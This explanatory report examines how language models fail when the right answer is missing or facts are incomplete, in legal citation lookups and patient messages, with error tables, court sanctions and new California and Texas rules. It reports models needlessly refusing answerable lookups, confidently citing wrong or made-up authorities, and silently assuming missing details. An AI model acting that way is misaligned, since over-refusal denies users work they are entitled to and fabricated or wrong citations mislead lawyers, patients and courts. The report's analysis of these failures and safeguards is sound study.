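Answer-removed questions are a reasonable stand-in for shortlists and search results, but a poor one for urgency levels, which missing-information questions match better. Neither kind of question predicts well how a model will behave when it writes freely. For example, among five models, Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on altered exam questions and best on physicians' adversarial queries.

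### Danger or artifact?

One argument for taking the tests seriously is that ordinary exams hide this weakness. Guo and colleagues point out that exam questions always come with a listed right answer and enough information to find it, while in medicine both are often missing. Their "humility deficit" is the gap between how often a model picks the right answer when it is listed and how often it abstains when it isn't. In the model families they tested, the gap generally widened as models got larger. A hospital that chose a model by its exam score could therefore overestimate how safely the model handles a list that lacks the right answer.

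Giving a model a way to decline may not be enough. A clinical system would probably have a button for passing the case to a person, similar to the "I need assistance" option that Guo and colleagues tested. When the only other option was a wrong answer, the models asked for assistance 36% of the time on average, less than the 50% expected from random choice. Adding "I don't know" to the options made the models pick wrong answers more often.

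The tests may exaggerate the danger, however. Researchers remove the right answer from a third or more of the questions, which may be far more often than it is missing in practice, and the model usually can't search again or ask anyone in these tests. People also fail to notice when the right answer is missing, and Handler and colleagues cite studies in which advanced models outperformed clinicians on several diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. Their study tested only models, so it doesn't show whether doctors would have done better on the same questions.

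The tests are also artificial, which makes the models look more capable than they would be in practice. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks measure performance under the best conditions, because experts have already put the facts in order and cut the irrelevant ones. A real client's account can be long, confused and incomplete.

A hospital or law firm can't learn its own error rate from these tests, because that rate depends partly on how often the right option is missing from its lists.

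### A thousand lookups

Suppose a law firm asks a model 1,000 times to pick the right case from search results, and in 50 of those searches the right case is missing. The table applies the error rates from Demir's test, in which models chose between legal holdings, to this example.

| Outcome | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Jev | pplx-decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right case missing, cites a wrong one | 19 | 15 | 28 |
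| Right case missing, declines | 31 | 35 | 22 |
| Right case listed, cites it | 815 | 581 | 823 |
| Right case listed, cites a wrong one | 95 | 120 | 110 |
| Right case listed, declines | 40 | 249 | 17 |

Jev has the lowest wrong-pick rate, but here it makes only four fewer wrong citations than Gemini. It also declines 209 more lookups for which the right case was listed.

The wrong-pick rate also leaves out wrong citations made when the right case was on the list. Demir doesn't report these separately, but they can be calculated from each model's overall accuracy and its two error rates. When the right case is listed, Gemini cites a wrong one about 10% of the time and Jev about 13%. Because the right case was missing in only 50 lookups, these errors greatly outnumber the wrong citations made when it was missing. In total, Jev makes 135 wrong citations and Gemini makes 114. Gemini also makes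 fewer needless refusals.

A refusal is also weaker evidence that the right case is missing from the list when cases are rarely missing. The right case is missing in 31 of Gemini's 71 refusals, but in only 35 of Jev's 284. A lawyer who finds the right case on the list after seven of every eight warnings may start ignoring them.

If the search missed half the cases instead, Jev would make fewer wrong citations than Gemini (214 compared with 239), but it would still needlessly decline 110 more lookups. The two would make the same number of wrong citations if the search missed about a quarter of the cases. A firm could estimate how often its own search misses the right case by checking past lookups by hand. If the true rate is 5%, a random sample of 400 lookups would give a margin of error of about two percentage points.

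The numbers for a real firm would differ. CaseHOLD's wrong options are deliberately worded like the right one, so models might make fewer errors on ordinary search results.

### How bad is a wrong citation?

Demir compares tools by multiplying the number of wrong citations by *k* and adding the number of needless reviews, where *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. A lower total is better. With 50 of 1,000 cases missing, the totals are:

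| *k* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Jev | pplx-decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 384 | 155 |
| 5 | 610 | 924 | 707 |
| 10 | 1,180 | 1,599 | 1,397 |

If the two errors are equally bad, Gemini and pplx-decider are practically tied, and the firm might prefer pplx-decider because it is far cheaper to run. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, Gemini is clearly better. Jev does worse than Gemini at every value of *k* in this example, but if half the cases were missing, Jev would do better than Gemini once *k* exceeded about 4.4.

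In Demir's own test, where 31% of questions had no correct holding listed, combining two models was the best policy for every pair at *k* = 5. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

Demir knows of no study that has measured *k* in legal research and uses these values only as illustrations. Court penalties give some idea of the consequences when an error reaches a judge. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. A Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99 for motions with nonexistent cases and made-up quotations. According to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*,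 a fine one cent higher would have required a notice to the State Bar.

A New York judge quoted by AFP warned that such errors waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, so a lawyer who considers only the risk of a fine will set *k* too low. But if the lawyer catches a wrong citation before filing, it may do little more harm than a needless review, so the average harm depends heavily on how many errors the lawyer catches.

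### Errors that reach the courts

The lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI errors. Demir reports that it listed 2,203 matters by October 19, 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support.

Those 933 matters most closely resemble choosing a wrong listed answer, because the authority exists but is the wrong one for the point. The count doesn't show how each error arose. A model may have chosen the nearest case because the right one was missing, or it may have misread the right case.

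The count also can't give an error rate, because it excludes filings that used AI without a problem. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses many errors that no court noticed or discussed. Some of the growth could come from more people using AI or from courts watching more closely, even if the models had improved.

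Specialized research tools don't remove the problem. Demir cites a 2025 evaluation in which commercial legal tools that search for documents before answering still made things up on 17% to 33% of queries. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### New rules in California and Texas

California's Senate Bill 574 became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. They may still use it for help, but they must take reasonable steps to verify its output. The law also bars court filings from containing any citation that a responsible attorney hasn't personally verified, whether or not it came from AI (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026).

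An earlier version of the California bill required the attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but the final version requires only verification. The difference matters for wrong picks, because a lawyer can confirm that a case exists without reading it. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the law firm Holland & Knight interprets the duty more broadly, saying that reasonable verification may include confirming that the case is still good law and supports the point.

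Under the law, attorneys also must not enter confidential or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system, subject to certain conditions. This protects clients, but it could also lead a lawyer to leave out the fact that decides the case. A model that doesn't detect the omission might then answer a different question from the client's.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would create a more explicit duty. Lawyers would have to make sure that no authority they cite to a court is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The last two terms cover the misuse of real cases. The proposal isn't final, and the State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists amendments on AI as open for comment until January 12, 2027.

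California's courts also have rules for their own use of AI. Demir notes that the courts must adopt policies that address invented output. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State's Generative AI Use* (2025), the statewide rule sets general legal and ethical principles but doesn't prescribe whether or how courts may use the tools.

In June 2026, the Texas Supreme Court proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch for its accuracy, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". Penalties could range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. But the court's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) adds that the rule isn't meant to govern disputes about how to interpret or apply existing authorities. A lawyer who cited the wrong case from a list might argue that the dispute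 is only about interpretation. The court expected the change to take effect on October 1, 2026, but its *Rules Advisories* list showed no final order as of September 4.

In both states, the person who files or signs a document must check its citations. These rules therefore allow the use of a tool that always picks a case, as long as someone verifies what it picks.

### People without a lawyer

Many people who go to court have no lawyer to do that checking. About three quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one self-represented party, according to figures that Lou and Shin cite. California's new citation duty applies to attorneys, while the Texas proposal would also cover people who represent themselves.

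In a survey of federal courts, chief judges and clerks named missing material information as a recurring problem in self-represented people's filings. Lou and Shin also describe an experiment in which lay people and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts. The lay writers were worse at reporting the legally relevant details, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the lay claims lower overall, though some lay writers did well and some lawyers did poorly.

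A model that detected the gaps could help such a person more than it helps a lawyer, because it could prompt for a deadline or an employer that the person hadn't thought to mention. But in one study that Lou and Shin cite, models answered 41% of incomplete prompts by silently assuming the missing details. In another, models became more confident as they received more context, even though it was still insufficient.

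Lou and Shin warn that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers. Lawyers supply the facts a stronger model needs and can spot its mistakes, while someone without legal training may do neither. Their argument relies partly on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training made abstention worse, but that finding comes from only two pairs of models. The comparison with lawyers also leaves out that many of these people would otherwise have no legal help. A flawed model could leave them better off even if it widened the gap between them and opponents who have lawyers.

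A lawyer who gets "none of these" as an answer can search again, but a tenant facing eviction may not know where to look. A low wrong-pick rate is therefore less useful to the tenant if it comes from frequent refusals, unless the tool also identifies what is missing or where to get help.

### Patients who leave things out

A patient at home is in a similar position, and the greatest risk may come from questions that seem harmless. Handler and colleagues found that models rarely withheld an answer to low-risk messages that lacked context. They expect this to matter in practice because many patients describe vague or changing symptoms with no obvious sign of danger.

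Their cautionary prompt added only a few instructions but changed Grok 3's replies considerably. Grok 3's first reply to the patient with hand tremors met few of the physicians' criteria and scored 0.08. With the prompt, it mentioned possible causes only briefly, advised seeing a healthcare provider and explained when to seek emergency care, which raised the score to 0.75. Across all the urgent messages that lacked context, Grok 3's failure rate fell from 19.6% to 6.1%.

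Even with the prompt, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 scored low on the adversarial queries, where models lose points for unsafe behavior. Without it, they lost more points than they earned, averaging −10.3% and −8.4%. The prompt raised their averages only to 4.9% and 6.6%.

Patients are unlikely to write such a prompt, so Handler and colleagues place most of the responsibility on developers and the institutions that deploy the models. They recommend the prompt to health systems as a basic precaution but advise against making it the main protection, especially in tools for patients.

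The study measured risky replies under controlled conditions. It didn't measure injuries, and it can't show how many patients would have followed the advice or how often a doctor would have corrected it in time. Handler and colleagues cite other research in which models that did well on exams were less reliable in realistic use.

### Comparing the safeguards

The safeguards catch different errors, and some need much more human work than others.

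| Safeguard | What it catches | What it costs | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautionary prompt (Handler and colleagues) | cut wrong picks on altered MedQA questions from 71% to 47% | about a point of accuracy for four of five models, more for Grok 3 | almost half of the altered questions |
| Agreement between two models (Demir) | cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% | raised needless reviews from 3.0% to 12.7% | mistakes that both models make |
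| Checklist of required facts (Afane and colleagues) | raised recognition of incomplete cases from 44% to 89% | several model runs per case, and a guide to what the law requires | gaps that the checklist doesn't cover |
| A lawyer reading every cited case | invented cases and real ones that don't support the point | time for every citation | a better case that nobody found |

Per 1,000 questions in Demir's test, the agreement rule removed 90 wrong citations and added 97 needless reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a needless review. It would be less useful to the firm whose search misses only 50 cases in 1,000, because it would cause about 175 needless reviews there if it flagged the same share of answerable lookups as in the test. It might also prevent fewer wrong citations, but Demir's published totals don't show how many of the prevented errors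 involved a missing case.

Counting only needless reviews also understates the workload, because a person has to handle the justified refusals too. In the lookup example, Gemini would send 71 lookups to a lawyer and Jev would send 284.

California lawyers will soon have to verify every citation they file, including those on which two models agree, so the agreement rule can't replace that check. Demir sees the rule as a way to point lawyers to the answers most likely to be wrong. A flagged citation would get a full reading and a new search, which adds less work when the lawyer has to verify the citation anyway than when they could have skipped the review.

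The checklist is the most useful of these safeguards when a fact is missing, because it lists that fact. Two models that give the same dose may have used the same assumed weight for the child, and the drug's guidelines won't include the child's actual weight. A checklist that requires a weight would prompt the nurse to weigh the child.
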